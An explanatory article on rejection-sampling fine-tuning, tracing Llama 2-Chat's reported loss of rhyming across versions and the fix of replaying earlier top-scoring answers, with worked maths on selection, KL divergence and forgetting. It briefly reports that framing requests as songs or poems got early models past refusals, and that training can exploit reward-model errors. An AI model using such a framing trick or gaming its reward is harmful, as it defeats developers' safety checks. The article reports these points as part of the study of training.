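# Loss of abilities when a language model is repeatedly re-trained on its own highest-scoring answers, and the use of earlier answers to prevent it

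## How does re-training on a model's own best-scored answers work?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improves a language model using text it produced itself. The model generates several answers to each of many prompts, a second model scores them, and developers train the first model further on the highest-scoring answers. They can then repeat the procedure with the improved model. Meta used this method in 2023 to build Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of its Llama 2 models. It reported that one version became worse at rhyming, which its researchers corrected by training again on high-scoring answers from earlier rounds.

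The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding the draws that fail a test. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert ranks the method among the most widely used and least documented in the field.

### From base model to reward model

The process starts with a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Llama 2's base models were trained on 2 trillion tokens. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers next apply supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers and adjust the network's weights to make those answers more probable. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that they stopped after collecting 27,540 such examples.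 By then the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with human-written ones, and the team moved its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them.

After this stage, the model can be treated as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The notation π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. Two answers to the same prompt are separate draws from that distribution, so they usually differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ.

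Reward models trained on human comparisons score the sampled answers. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, chose the better one, and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons and used them to train the reward models, which take a prompt and an answer and return a single score. Each reward model began as a copy of the chat model, with the part that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs the score.

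The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from paired contests. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over all the comparisons. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt would change nothing. A score therefore measures little beyond how an answer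 compares with other answers to the same prompt.

On held-out comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' preferences only 63.2% of the time. The figure was 80.7% when annotators had rated one answer significantly better, but 54.7%, slightly above chance, when they saw almost no difference. A policy's answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so the reward model's accuracy in choosing among them is probably towards the lower end of that range.

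### One prompt through one round

Suppose the developers sample K = 4 answers to the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" The answers and scores below are invented.

| Answer | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ice is lighter than water. | 0.9 |
| B | Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid. | 1.7 |
| C | Trapped air lifts the ice. | 0.4 |
| D | Starts correctly, repeats itself and breaks off. | −0.6 |

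Answer B has the highest score. By the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead of 0.8 over A corresponds to a 69% chance that a person would prefer B, and its lead of 2.3 over D to a 91% chance. The prompt and answer B go into the training set as if a person had written B as an example to imitate. The other three answers are discarded, so the training set doesn't show that C contains an error or that A came fairly close. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of B, token by token, along with that of the highest-scoring answers to thousands of other prompts.

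Picking the highest-scoring of K answers without fine-tuning the model is called best-of-K. A company can do this when serving customers, by generating K answers to each request and showing only the top one. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes the training method as learning to imitate this best-of-K policy, which avoids having to sample K answers for every request.

Suppose one in five of the policy's answers mentions density, and the reward model always scores those answers above the others. The probability that four draws all miss density is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the highest-scoring answer mentions it 59% of the time. Fine-tuning on these answers pushes the policy's rate from 20% towards 59%, and a larger K raises that target. Touvron and colleagues found that the gap between the best and the median score widened as they drew more samples, up to the 100 they tried. They also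 found that the best sampling temperature changed during training and needed adjusting between versions.

Selecting the best answer to each prompt keeps every prompt in the training data. Lambert gives an invented example of five prompts with four scored answers each. Taking the five highest scores in the whole table would select two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scores only 0.6. Selecting this way could remove a kind of request that tends to score low, even though scores aren't comparable between prompts. Apple's version of the method keeps the best answer to each prompt for this reason, according to a 2024 article in Interconnects, a newsletter on model training.

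A round is one pass of sampling, scoring, selecting and fine-tuning. Each new round samples answers from the model produced by the previous round. Llama 2-Chat went through five successive versions.

### What a repeated loop has to settle

When re-training is repeated, developers have to choose which rounds' samples enter the training set. They can use only the highest-scoring answers from the latest round, as Meta did up to the third version of Llama 2-Chat, or also include earlier ones, which is called replay. *EvolveSearch* (2025) trains a web-search agent on samples pooled from the current and previous iterations, keeping those with the most tool calls.

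Methods also differ in the starting checkpoint, the set of weights from which each round's fine-tuning begins. In RAFT, each stage continues from the current model. *EvolveSearch* instead starts from the base model every time and trains it on the pooled data. Touvron and colleagues mention, while discussing temperature, that each new version of Llama 2-Chat started "from the base model", but they don't say whether they mean the pretrained model or the first fine-tuned one.

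The choice of starting weights affects how much the choice of training answers matters. When training continues from the last round's weights, the model keeps what it learned in earlier rounds unless new training overwrites it. When training restarts from an older checkpoint, the new model can recover what was learned in later rounds only from the training set. The result therefore depends most on the newest highest-scoring answers when training restarts and uses only those answers.

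The remaining choice is whether to update the reward model as the policy changes. The reward model learned from answers by earlier policies, and its accuracy can drop quickly on answers from a policy that has since changed. Meta collected new comparisons every week, using the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat, and retrained its reward models on them. RAFT uses the same reward function at every stage. A verifiable reward, meaning an exact check such as a matching final answer or a passed software test, mostly removes the need for updates. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, avoided learned reward models when it trained its R1 model to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites the resources needed to retrain them and their tendency to reward flawed answers once large-scale training starts to exploit their errors.

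### How PPO differs

When Meta built Llama 2-Chat, the usual alternative was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO draws a batch of answers from the policy, which is the model being trained, and scores them. It then compares each score with a prediction from another network, the critic. PPO makes answers that score above the prediction more probable and those that score below it less probable, and it limits the size of each change to keep the policy from shifting abruptly. It then discards the batch and draws a new one from the updated policy.

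Touvron and colleagues say that rejection sampling and PPO differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it draws K answers to each prompt, while PPO draws one. PPO has more depth because its samples come from a policy that is updated at every step, while rejection sampling uses the same policy for a whole round. Their PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations. PPO also needs more memory. Dong and colleagues count four models that it holds in memory at once (the policy, a reference copy, the critic and the reward model), while RAFT can load its models one at a time.

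*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) provides evidence on how much constant resampling matters. It compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the critic with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. Both methods were used to train a 4-billion-parameter model on counting puzzles with exact answers. On the central set of prompts, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy on test problems, while a single round of rejection sampling reached 66.9%, about the same as the base model before this training. Three rounds, each with fresh samples, reached 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times and also learned from wrong answers, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the remaining gap. The experiment covers only one synthetic task and one model, so the size of the effect may not carry over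 to chat.

PPO for language models usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

in units called nats. Take the ice example and sort all answers into two outcomes, those that mention density and those that do not. The old policy splits 20% to 80% and the new one 59% to 41%. The divergence is 0.59 × ln(0.59/0.20) + 0.41 × ln(0.41/0.80), or about 0.36 nats. An unchanged policy would score zero, and one that always mentioned density would score ln 5, about 1.61. The order matters, since swapping the two distributions gives about 0.32. If the new policy produces something that the old one never would, the divergence becomes infinite, and for that reason a penalty in this form holds the policy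 close to answers that the original could already give.

Meta's PPO stage maximised the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy, with β at 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. The team found that the penalty stabilised training and reduced cases in which the reward model gave high scores to answers that people rated poorly. Standard rejection-sampling fine-tuning omits this penalty, but Dong and colleagues offer it as an option, subtracting it from each answer's score before ranking. The penalty is also no longer universal in reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model for coding and agent tasks, describes removing it from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement.

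### Relatives and present use

Several methods use the same loop under other names. RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) is essentially the same algorithm, and *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats the two names as interchangeable. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) also draws each round's samples from the latest policy. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) trains a model on its own written-out reasoning, but it generates only one answer per problem, always choosing the most probable next token, whereas RAFT draws several. Expert iteration is an older and more general idea from research on board games. A slow procedure such as search finds better moves than the policy would make alone, and the policy then learns to imitate them.

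The 2023 loop got nearly all its improvement from rejection sampling and used PPO only at the end. By 2024, according to Interconnects, Meta's Llama 3 team had settled on repeated rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers together. Since then, rejection sampling has been used regularly between stages of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning, sampled many answers from it and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples on other subjects, partly from an earlier model's training data, fine-tuned its base model on the mixture, and then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes this recipe as a loop in which each stage produces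 training data for the next.

Reports from 2026 describe the same pattern. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) covers a vision-language model for physical-world agents. Its developers sampled four answers per query from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, kept those that passed the verifiable reward, and used them to train a fresh copy from the pretraining checkpoint. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful attempts from preliminary reinforcement-learning runs to the supervised data. GLM-5's developers used rejection sampling to build training examples for logic, coding and agent tasks.

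The same term also covers training on answers from another model. *Marathoner* (2026) fine-tunes a 9-billion-parameter model on 40,820 successful task attempts by a teacher model, Kimi K3. Meta similarly trained the smaller Llama 2-Chat models on answers from the largest, 70-billion-parameter version, which was the only one trained on its own highest-scoring answers.

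## What happened in Llama 2-Chat, and what did Meta change?

Meta labelled the five versions of Llama 2-Chat as RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on human preferences. Each round used the best reward model available at the time. A round's winners are the answers selected for training.

The smaller Llama 2-Chat models learned from the 70-billion-parameter model's highest-scoring answers, so a weakness in those answers could affect models of every size. Touvron and colleagues left studying the effects of this transfer for later work.

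| Version | Where its winners came from | New in training |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | The first fine-tuned model | Rejection sampling |
| V2 | V1 | |
| V3 | V2 | |
| V4 | V3, plus top samples from earlier rounds | Ghost Attention, which Meta applied after V3 |
| V5 | V4, plus top samples from earlier rounds | PPO on top of rejection sampling |

Touvron and colleagues state the source of the winners explicitly only for V3. The other rows follow from their general description.

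### The loss and the remedy

Meta was still using only the highest-scoring answers from the latest round, so V3 trained on answers from V2 but none from V1 or the first fine-tuned model. The versions kept improving overall, but the team noticed that some capabilities had got worse. The one example it gives is that V3 had more trouble than earlier versions writing rhyming poems.

In later versions, Meta added the top-performing samples from all earlier rounds to the training data. It reported that performance improved considerably and that the change addressed the problems it had noticed. New answers still came from the latest model, a practice Meta kept for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta compared the change to earlier work in reinforcement learning, including AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II.

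The published evidence for this is thin. Touvron and colleagues found the loss through "qualitative analysis", which presumably means that people compared poems from different versions. They don't report how many poems were compared, how many people read them, or whether the readers knew which version had produced each poem. They acknowledge that they present no figures for the recovery, and they give none for the loss either. They also don't name the other capabilities that declined, so rhyming is the only known case.

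The team reports no count of rhymes in poems from V2, V3 and V4, which would have shown how much of the ability was lost and recovered. It did take a measurement after a similar observation about safety training. When the team trained models on increasing amounts of safety data, the average helpfulness score stayed level, but people who talked to the models noticed more cautious answers to some questions. The team then trained a classifier to detect refusals and used it to check answers to ordinary helpfulness prompts and to 210 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as a request for a recipe called "Christmas Crack". Even the model with the most safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts, though it refused far more of the alarming-looking ones.

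The closest published measurement is of how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The team gave its models ten creative prompts, such as "Write a poem", and ten factual ones, and sampled 25 answers to each at a range of temperatures. It used Self-BLEU to measure how much the answers to each prompt overlapped in wording. After preference training, answers to factual prompts became nearly identical even at high temperatures, while answers to creative prompts stayed varied. This result doesn't contradict the reported loss, because poems can differ from one another and still fail to rhyme.

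Time pressure may explain the lack of numbers. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), Thomas Scialom, the paper's last author, said the team had "rushed so fast" from the first Llama to the second. He also said the team held back the 34-billion-parameter model when it released the others, because investigating an unexplained safety result in that model could have taken up to three more weeks. A team on that schedule had little reason to run extra experiments on a fault that seemed to have gone away, though Scialom was not discussing rhyme.

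### What Meta's checks could detect

To choose between models in each round, the team first compared their scores from its latest reward models, which was quick and cheap. It then asked people to rate the major versions. To test whether the scores followed human judgement, the team had also asked three annotators to rate answers on a seven-point scale. Answers with higher ratings tended to get higher scores.

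The team knew that this relationship might not last, and cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. As a safeguard, it also scored the models with a second, more general reward model, trained on a range of open-source preference datasets. Touvron and colleagues report that they had not yet seen the reward diverge from human preferences, and suggest that updating the models in rounds may have helped. However, Meta had also used open-source comparisons to train its own helpfulness reward model, so the second reward model was not fully independent and the two could share some errors.

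Meta also compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2-Chat higher on both after V3. Those reward models might have been biased towards the system they had helped to train, so Meta also used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge and randomised the order of the two answers. Llama 2-Chat's lead shrank, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

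Average scores like these can easily hide a narrow loss. Suppose six of the 584 helpfulness prompts were requests for rhyming verse. If the old version won on all six and the new version lost on all six, the win rate would fall by about one percentage point, and small gains on other prompts would offset the drop. Meta doesn't say how many of the prompts were requests for verse.

Human raters compared the finished models with other companies' models on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each. The largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. Excluding ties, its win rate was about 53%, lower than when GPT-4 was the judge, although the two tests used different prompts. The human test included creative writing, but raters judged only which answer was better overall. The published results also don't compare V3 with V2, so they cannot confirm the loss.

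A direct comparison between versions was the check best suited to catching this problem. After training a new version, the team used it and the previous one to generate answers for the next batch of human comparisons. Annotators wrote new prompts and chose between answers from different models, which showed whether the new version had become worse. If enough of them asked for poems, they would have seen V3's rhymes next to V2's. Touvron and colleagues don't publish the results by version or by type of prompt, and they don't say whether this is how they found the problem.

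### What else changed between versions

Meta claims that training on earlier top-scoring answers fixed the problem, based on a comparison of versions before and after the change. Several other parts of the training also changed over the same period.

The human comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, with 3.7% of them in the first three batches and 45% in the last three. Each new version of the chat model could therefore learn from a reward model trained on more data. As the chat models improved, the comparisons became harder to judge, and annotators more often marked two answers as nearly equal. The reward models were least accurate on such pairs. A later reward model might have valued rhyme more or less than an earlier one.

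The prompts also changed, because Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple ones, then move to more complex ones and teach the model new skills. The average length of a comparison, counting the prompt, the earlier conversation and the answer, rose from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Louis Martin, the second author of the paper by Touvron and colleagues, explained on its Hugging Face discussion page that rejection sampling used all the prompts from the reward-model data. If the batches before V3 contained few requests for poems, or the batches before V4 contained many, the model's ability to rhyme could have fallen and recovered without the reuse of top-scoring answers from earlier versions.

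This overlap between new data and new versions is common. According to Interconnects, laboratories train in rounds largely because annotation companies deliver data in rounds, so a new version tends to come with new prompts and comparisons, whatever else its developers change.

After V3, Meta also introduced Ghost Attention, a technique to help the model keep following an instruction through a long conversation. Earlier versions would forget an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. Meta attached the instruction to every user message, sampled replies from its latest model, and then removed the instruction from all but the first message before training on the result. The technique raised the model's recall of a persona or hobby at the fourth turn from 10% to 100%, and recall stayed at 100% up to the twentieth turn. The new version therefore received another kind of self-generated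 training data at about the same time as the highest-scoring answers from earlier versions. Better instruction-following might also help a model that has been asked for rhymes, but Meta did not test this, and one of its examples uses haiku, which don't need to rhyme.

Meta was also doing safety training at the same time. Its testers found that asking for a song, story or poem reliably got early models to produce content they would otherwise refuse. Meta used data from these tests in later training, which may have affected how the model responded to requests for verse. The paper doesn't specify which versions were tested or link the tests to rhyming.

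Meta added PPO only after V4, so PPO can't have contributed to the recovery if the rhymes had already improved in V4. Touvron and colleagues refer only to "subsequent iterations", so the improvement could have first appeared in V5.

The paper does not compare V4 models trained with and without the earlier winners. The recovery is consistent with Meta's explanation, but also with a change in the prompts, in the reward model or in several things at once. Meta did run a controlled experiment on the effect of safety data. It trained six models with the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 samples, and varied only the amount of safety data, from none to about 100,000 samples, so differences between the models could be attributed to the safety data.

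### What the paper leaves open

Someone trying to reproduce the remedy would have to guess at important details.

Touvron and colleagues do not make clear how Meta combined the old and new samples. Meta may have kept the best sample for each prompt from every round and trained on all of them, or it may have pooled each prompt's samples from all rounds and kept only the best one. Touvron and colleagues write that they had earlier restricted selection to the "bag" of samples from the preceding round, which suggests that they then pooled samples from more rounds. But they also describe the additions as samples "used in" V1 and V2, which suggests that these had already been selected in those rounds.

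This choice could determine whether old poems return to the training set. In an invented example, three rounds each produce a winner for the same request, a rhyming poem about the sea. The current reward model gives the oldest poem 1.1, the next 1.5 and the newest 1.9, although the oldest has the best rhymes. If Meta kept every round's winner, all three poems go into the training set. If it kept only the best answer from one pool, only the newest goes in, and adding the earlier samples to the pool makes no difference for this prompt.

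It is also unclear whether Meta rescored the old samples. The reward model had changed since V1, and scores from two reward models are not on a common scale, because only differences between scores from the same model are meaningful. Choosing the best answer from a single pool would therefore require rescoring the old samples. Keeping each round's winner would avoid this, but some of the training data would then have been selected by an older reward model trained on far fewer comparisons. The paper also omits the proportion of old samples to new ones, so the earlier winners could have made up most of the training set or a small part of it.

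It is still unclear which checkpoint Meta started from when it trained each version. The paper's remark about starting "from the base model" suggests that Meta went back to an early model each time. But Martin wrote on the discussion page that the team sampled answers to the whole dataset from one checkpoint, selected the best, and then fine-tuned "the checkpoint" once on the results, which seems to mean that V3 began with V2's weights.

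Other passages don't settle it. In the safety-data experiment, the team fine-tuned the pretrained model, but those were test models and may not have been trained the same way as the main versions. The paper also uses "pretrained" loosely. It describes PPO as optimising the pretrained language model, but says elsewhere that the team applied PPO to a model that had already gone through rejection sampling.

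Which weights V3 started from affects what kind of failure this was. If V3 continued from V2's weights, the new training must have weakened an ability it already had. If V3 started again from an older checkpoint, its ability to rhyme had to come from that checkpoint and from V2's highest-scoring answers. Whether that checkpoint was the pretrained model or the first fine-tuned model could also matter, because the human-written examples used to train the latter included a rhyming poem about the first ten chemical elements. Touvron and colleagues call the problem "forgetting", a term that strictly fits only if training continued from V2.

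## Why would training on the best answers make a model worse at something?

Training on high-scoring answers can weaken a skill in three ways. The first is forgetting, where new training overwrites the weights that carried the skill. The second is narrowing, where the training answers lose variety from one round to the next because the model trains only on the answers that were selected. Third, the reward model can mistakenly give higher scores to answers that lack the skill. These causes can act together, and someone reading V3's poems could not have told them apart.

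Damage to the weights can build up over several rounds only if each version starts from the previous version's weights. If every version of Llama 2-Chat restarted from the base model, V2 could affect V3 only through the answers it supplied as training data, so a loss that grew from version to version would have to have been passed on through those answers.

### Overwriting the weights

A neural network uses the same weights for many abilities, so an update that improves one kind of answer can worsen another. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured this in a procedure close to one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They sampled answers to one kind of task from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers for two epochs (passes through the data). They then tested the models on other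 tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests. For a similar gain on the trained task, these models lost significantly more on the other tasks than models trained by reinforcement learning. Smaller training steps reduced the damage, but the models then improved less on the trained task, even with more epochs.

The age of the samples greatly affected how much the models forgot. When Chen and colleagues drew new answers from the current model at the start of every epoch, the two Qwen models they tested showed little or no forgetting. These models also did at least about as well on the trained task as models fine-tuned on answers from a much larger model. A loop that continues from the last round's weights and samples from the latest model is similar, so severe forgetting in the weights is not an obvious explanation for V3's lost abilities. But Meta's rounds were much longer than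 these epochs, so its samples had more time to go out of date.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that, of the quantities they tested, the best predictor of how much a model forgets was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned policy, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment, where measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In one of their training methods, which amounts to rejection sampling, the model sampled new answers from its current policy at every step and learned only from the correct ones. Models trained this way forgot about as little as models trained with GRPO, so discarding the wrong answers does not seem to cause forgetting.

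Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older abilities, and Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments. Both groups also trained models on one narrow task and tested them on others, whereas Meta's prompts covered a wide range. If V3's prompts included many requests for verse, V3 would have practised writing it during training, and a decline in its verse would suggest that the poems selected for training were the cause.

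### How selection narrows the answers

An idealised loop shows how quickly selection can concentrate a policy on its highest-scoring answers. Assume that the reward model never changes, no two answers have equal scores, and the policy learns to imitate the selected answers perfectly. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability density of answer y, and let F(y) be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than y, so an answer at the 90th percentile has F = 0.9.

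The best of K samples scores no higher than y only if all K samples do, which happens with probability F(y)^K. Differentiating this gives the density of the winner:

$$p_1(y) = K\,F(y)^{K-1}\,p(y)$$

The factor K appears because any of the K draws could produce y, and the other K − 1 draws must all score lower.

If imitation is perfect, the new policy's scores have the cumulative distribution F^K. The next round raises this to the power K again, giving F^(K²). After t rounds the exponent is K^t, so t rounds of best-of-K select exactly as strongly as one round of best-of-K^t. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this property in *BOND* to save computation. They train a policy to imitate the best of a few samples, then sample from the improved policy and repeat. Three rounds at K = 10 need 30 samples per prompt and, in the ideal case, have the same effect as choosing the best of 1,000.

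The next table gives the factor by which an answer's probability has changed after each round, again with K = 10.

| Answer's place in the original policy's scores | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.02 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 90th percentile | 3.9 | 0.003 | practically 0 |
| 99th percentile | 9.1 | 37 | 0.04 |
| 99.9th percentile | 9.9 | 91 | 368 |

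An answer at the 90th percentile becomes almost four times as likely after the first round, but its probability falls to nearly zero after the second. By the third round, half of the model's answers come from what was originally the top 0.07%.

The KL divergence from the original policy summarises the shift. It is the average, over the winners, of the logarithm of the factor in the table. With n = K^t this works out as

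$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

At K = 10 the divergence is 1.4 nats after one round, 3.6 after two and 5.9 after three. Under the formula it keeps growing without levelling off, by about 2.3 nats (the natural logarithm of 10) with each further round. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly measured the divergence in the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new one. In their image experiment, the direction used here predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation. Strong selection could therefore increase forgetting too, at least where training continues from the previous weights.

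A model can narrow even when selection doesn't always choose the top answer. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a gentler rule, in which users pick a favourite from K generated images. Higher-scoring images are more likely to win, following the Bradley-Terry formula extended to K options, but any of them can. Under this rule, as under best-of-K, no output can become more than K times as likely in a single round. The expected value of the exponentiated reward still rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that variance eventually shrinks to zero as the model converges on the highest-scoring outputs it could originally produce. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) likewise warns that self-trained models can start with broad variety and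 still collapse when selection favours one objective.

Selection systematically reduces the share of poems that rhyme only if rhyme is associated with lower scores. If rhyming and unrhymed poems had exactly the same distribution of scores, the share that rhymed would stay constant through any number of rounds, even as narrowing made the poems more alike.

### How a skill can decline when the score ignores it

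A short calculation gives the effect of such an association. Let s(y) be 1 if a poem rhymes and 0 if it does not, so that the average of s is the share of poems that rhyme. Let w(y) be the poem's selection weight, meaning the winner density divided by the original density. Weights above 1 belong to poems that become more common, and the weights average 1 under the original policy. The new share of rhyming poems is the original policy's average of w times s, and the change in the share is therefore

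$$\Delta \bar{s} = \mathbb{E}[w\,s] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s)$$

A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers with high selection weights, and rarer if those weights tend to be low. This is the selection part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives the equation and connects it to many of the algorithms used to train neural networks. The full equation has a second term for traits that change between generations. That term is zero here because whether a given poem rhymes does not depend on which model wrote it.

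The rule requires only a correlation, so it can apply even if the reward model does not respond to rhyme. Poets often change the usual word order to place a rhyme at the end of a line. Suppose a language model does this too, and the reward model gives low scores to awkward phrasing. Rhyming poems would then win less often, and their share would fall every round. Best-of-K also uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps, as Sessa and colleagues point out. When two poems are otherwise equal, a very small penalty for awkward phrasing decides the choice just as a large one would.

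Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the same equation to language models. They first trained a simulated policy that chose among 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each answer, and some answers also had a trait that the reward ignored. The trait spread when it correlated positively with quality and declined when it correlated negatively, although the reward function was the same in every run. When no answer had the trait, training could not introduce it.

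Soubki and colleagues then trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the model earned a reward only for a correct answer. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. To measure the trait, they tested how far a wrong suggestion pulled the model towards it. In the runs where suggestions had been right at least half the time, the model ended up accepting almost every wrong suggestion. The covariance, summed over the training steps, closely matched the measured change. This experiment used GRPO, but the rule requires only the probability of each answer before and after an update, so it also applies to rejection sampling.

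An invented example shows the size of the effect when the disadvantage is modest. Suppose 40% of a policy's poems rhyme, K is 2, and an unrhymed poem beats a rhyming one 60% of the time. If p is the share that rhyme, both samples rhyme with probability p², and then the winner certainly rhymes. One sample rhymes and the other does not with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the rhyming poem wins 40% of the time. The new share is

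$$p' = p^2 + 0.4 \times 2p(1-p) = 0.8p + 0.2p^2$$

| | Share of poems that rhyme |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 40% |
| After one round | 35.2% |
| After two rounds | 30.6% |
| After three rounds | 26.4% |

The covariance rule gives the same answer. In the first round, rhyming poems have an average selection weight of 0.88 and unrhymed ones 1.08. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.88 − 0.4, or −0.048, which is the fall of 4.8 percentage points. After three rounds the share of rhyming poems has fallen by a third, though no single round reduced it by more than about a seventh. As rhyming poems become rarer, they are compared mostly with unrhymed ones, and their share falls by nearly a fifth per round. This example illustrates the arithmetic and does not model Llama 2, for which none of these quantities is public.

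In the rhyming example, a reward model's random errors would have a different effect from its consistent ones. Meta's reward model was only slightly better than chance on pairs of answers that annotators considered nearly equal. If its mistakes were unrelated to rhyme, they would make the selection less accurate without raising or lowering the share of rhyming poems. But a small error that always went against rhyming poems would add up over the rounds. Ferbach and colleagues found a related effect in images, where retraining a model on outputs selected by a classifier's confidence amplified the classifier's biases. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, a 2025 analysis, also reports that the results of repeated retraining depend on how good the verifier is.

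The share of rhyming poems can fall even when the reward model is accurate, if readers who ask for "a poem" prefer unrhymed verse. The reward model is wrong when it scores a smooth unrhymed poem above a rhyming one for a user who asked for rhymes.

### Rare styles and changing prompts

Chance can remove a style even when the reward model scores it without bias. Suppose 1% of a policy's winning poems are villanelles, and the next training set contains 100 winning poems. The probability that none of them is a villanelle is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the policy imitates its training set perfectly, the loss is permanent, because it will write no more villanelles that could be selected for later training sets. If each round trains on 100 poems, the chance that the form has disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds and 62% after three.

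Larger training sets make such an accident much less likely. With 10,000 poems instead of 100, the chance of missing the form in one round is practically zero. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds a similar result for models that train only on the previous model's output, without any selection. It finds that collapse is unavoidable if the number of samples stays fixed, but that large enough samples can keep the error arbitrarily close to the first model's. Chance alone would be unlikely to remove rhyme from a large set of poems, because rhyme is common in verse, but it could more easily remove particular forms or rhyme schemes.

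Experiments on repeated self-training suggest that verse is especially at risk. *No Model Required* (2026) describes work by Guo and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on their own output over several generations and tracked the variety of its vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. Sentence structure lost variety fastest, and creative tasks were the most vulnerable.

A skill can also fade because the prompts change. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 prompts in an early round ask for verse, but only 0.5% of the 10,000 in a later round do. The model now trains on 50 poems instead of 200. If it restarts from an older checkpoint, it gets a quarter of the practice at verse. If it continues from the last version, it gets less rehearsal of an ability that the rest of the training might overwrite. The smaller set is also more likely to leave out a rare form by chance. If a form makes up 1% of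 poems, the chance of missing it rises from 13% with 200 poems to 61% with 50.

This would happen even if the reward model were perfect and the answers to each prompt stayed as varied as before. It could plausibly have contributed in Meta's case, since the prompts changed between rounds, but Meta has not published how many of them asked for poetry.

### Where a real loop departs from the ideal

Fine-tuning changes a model less than the best-of-K^t result implies. A model trained on one winning answer per prompt learns some of that answer's features and keeps much of its earlier behaviour. When Sessa and colleagues tested imitation alone on a summarisation task, it reached the high-scoring answers more slowly than methods that also used reinforcement learning. If each version restarts from the base model, fine-tuning also has to make the full change from that model each time. Meta's measurements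 suggest that narrowing was far from complete, since Llama 2-Chat's answers to creative prompts stayed varied after preference training.

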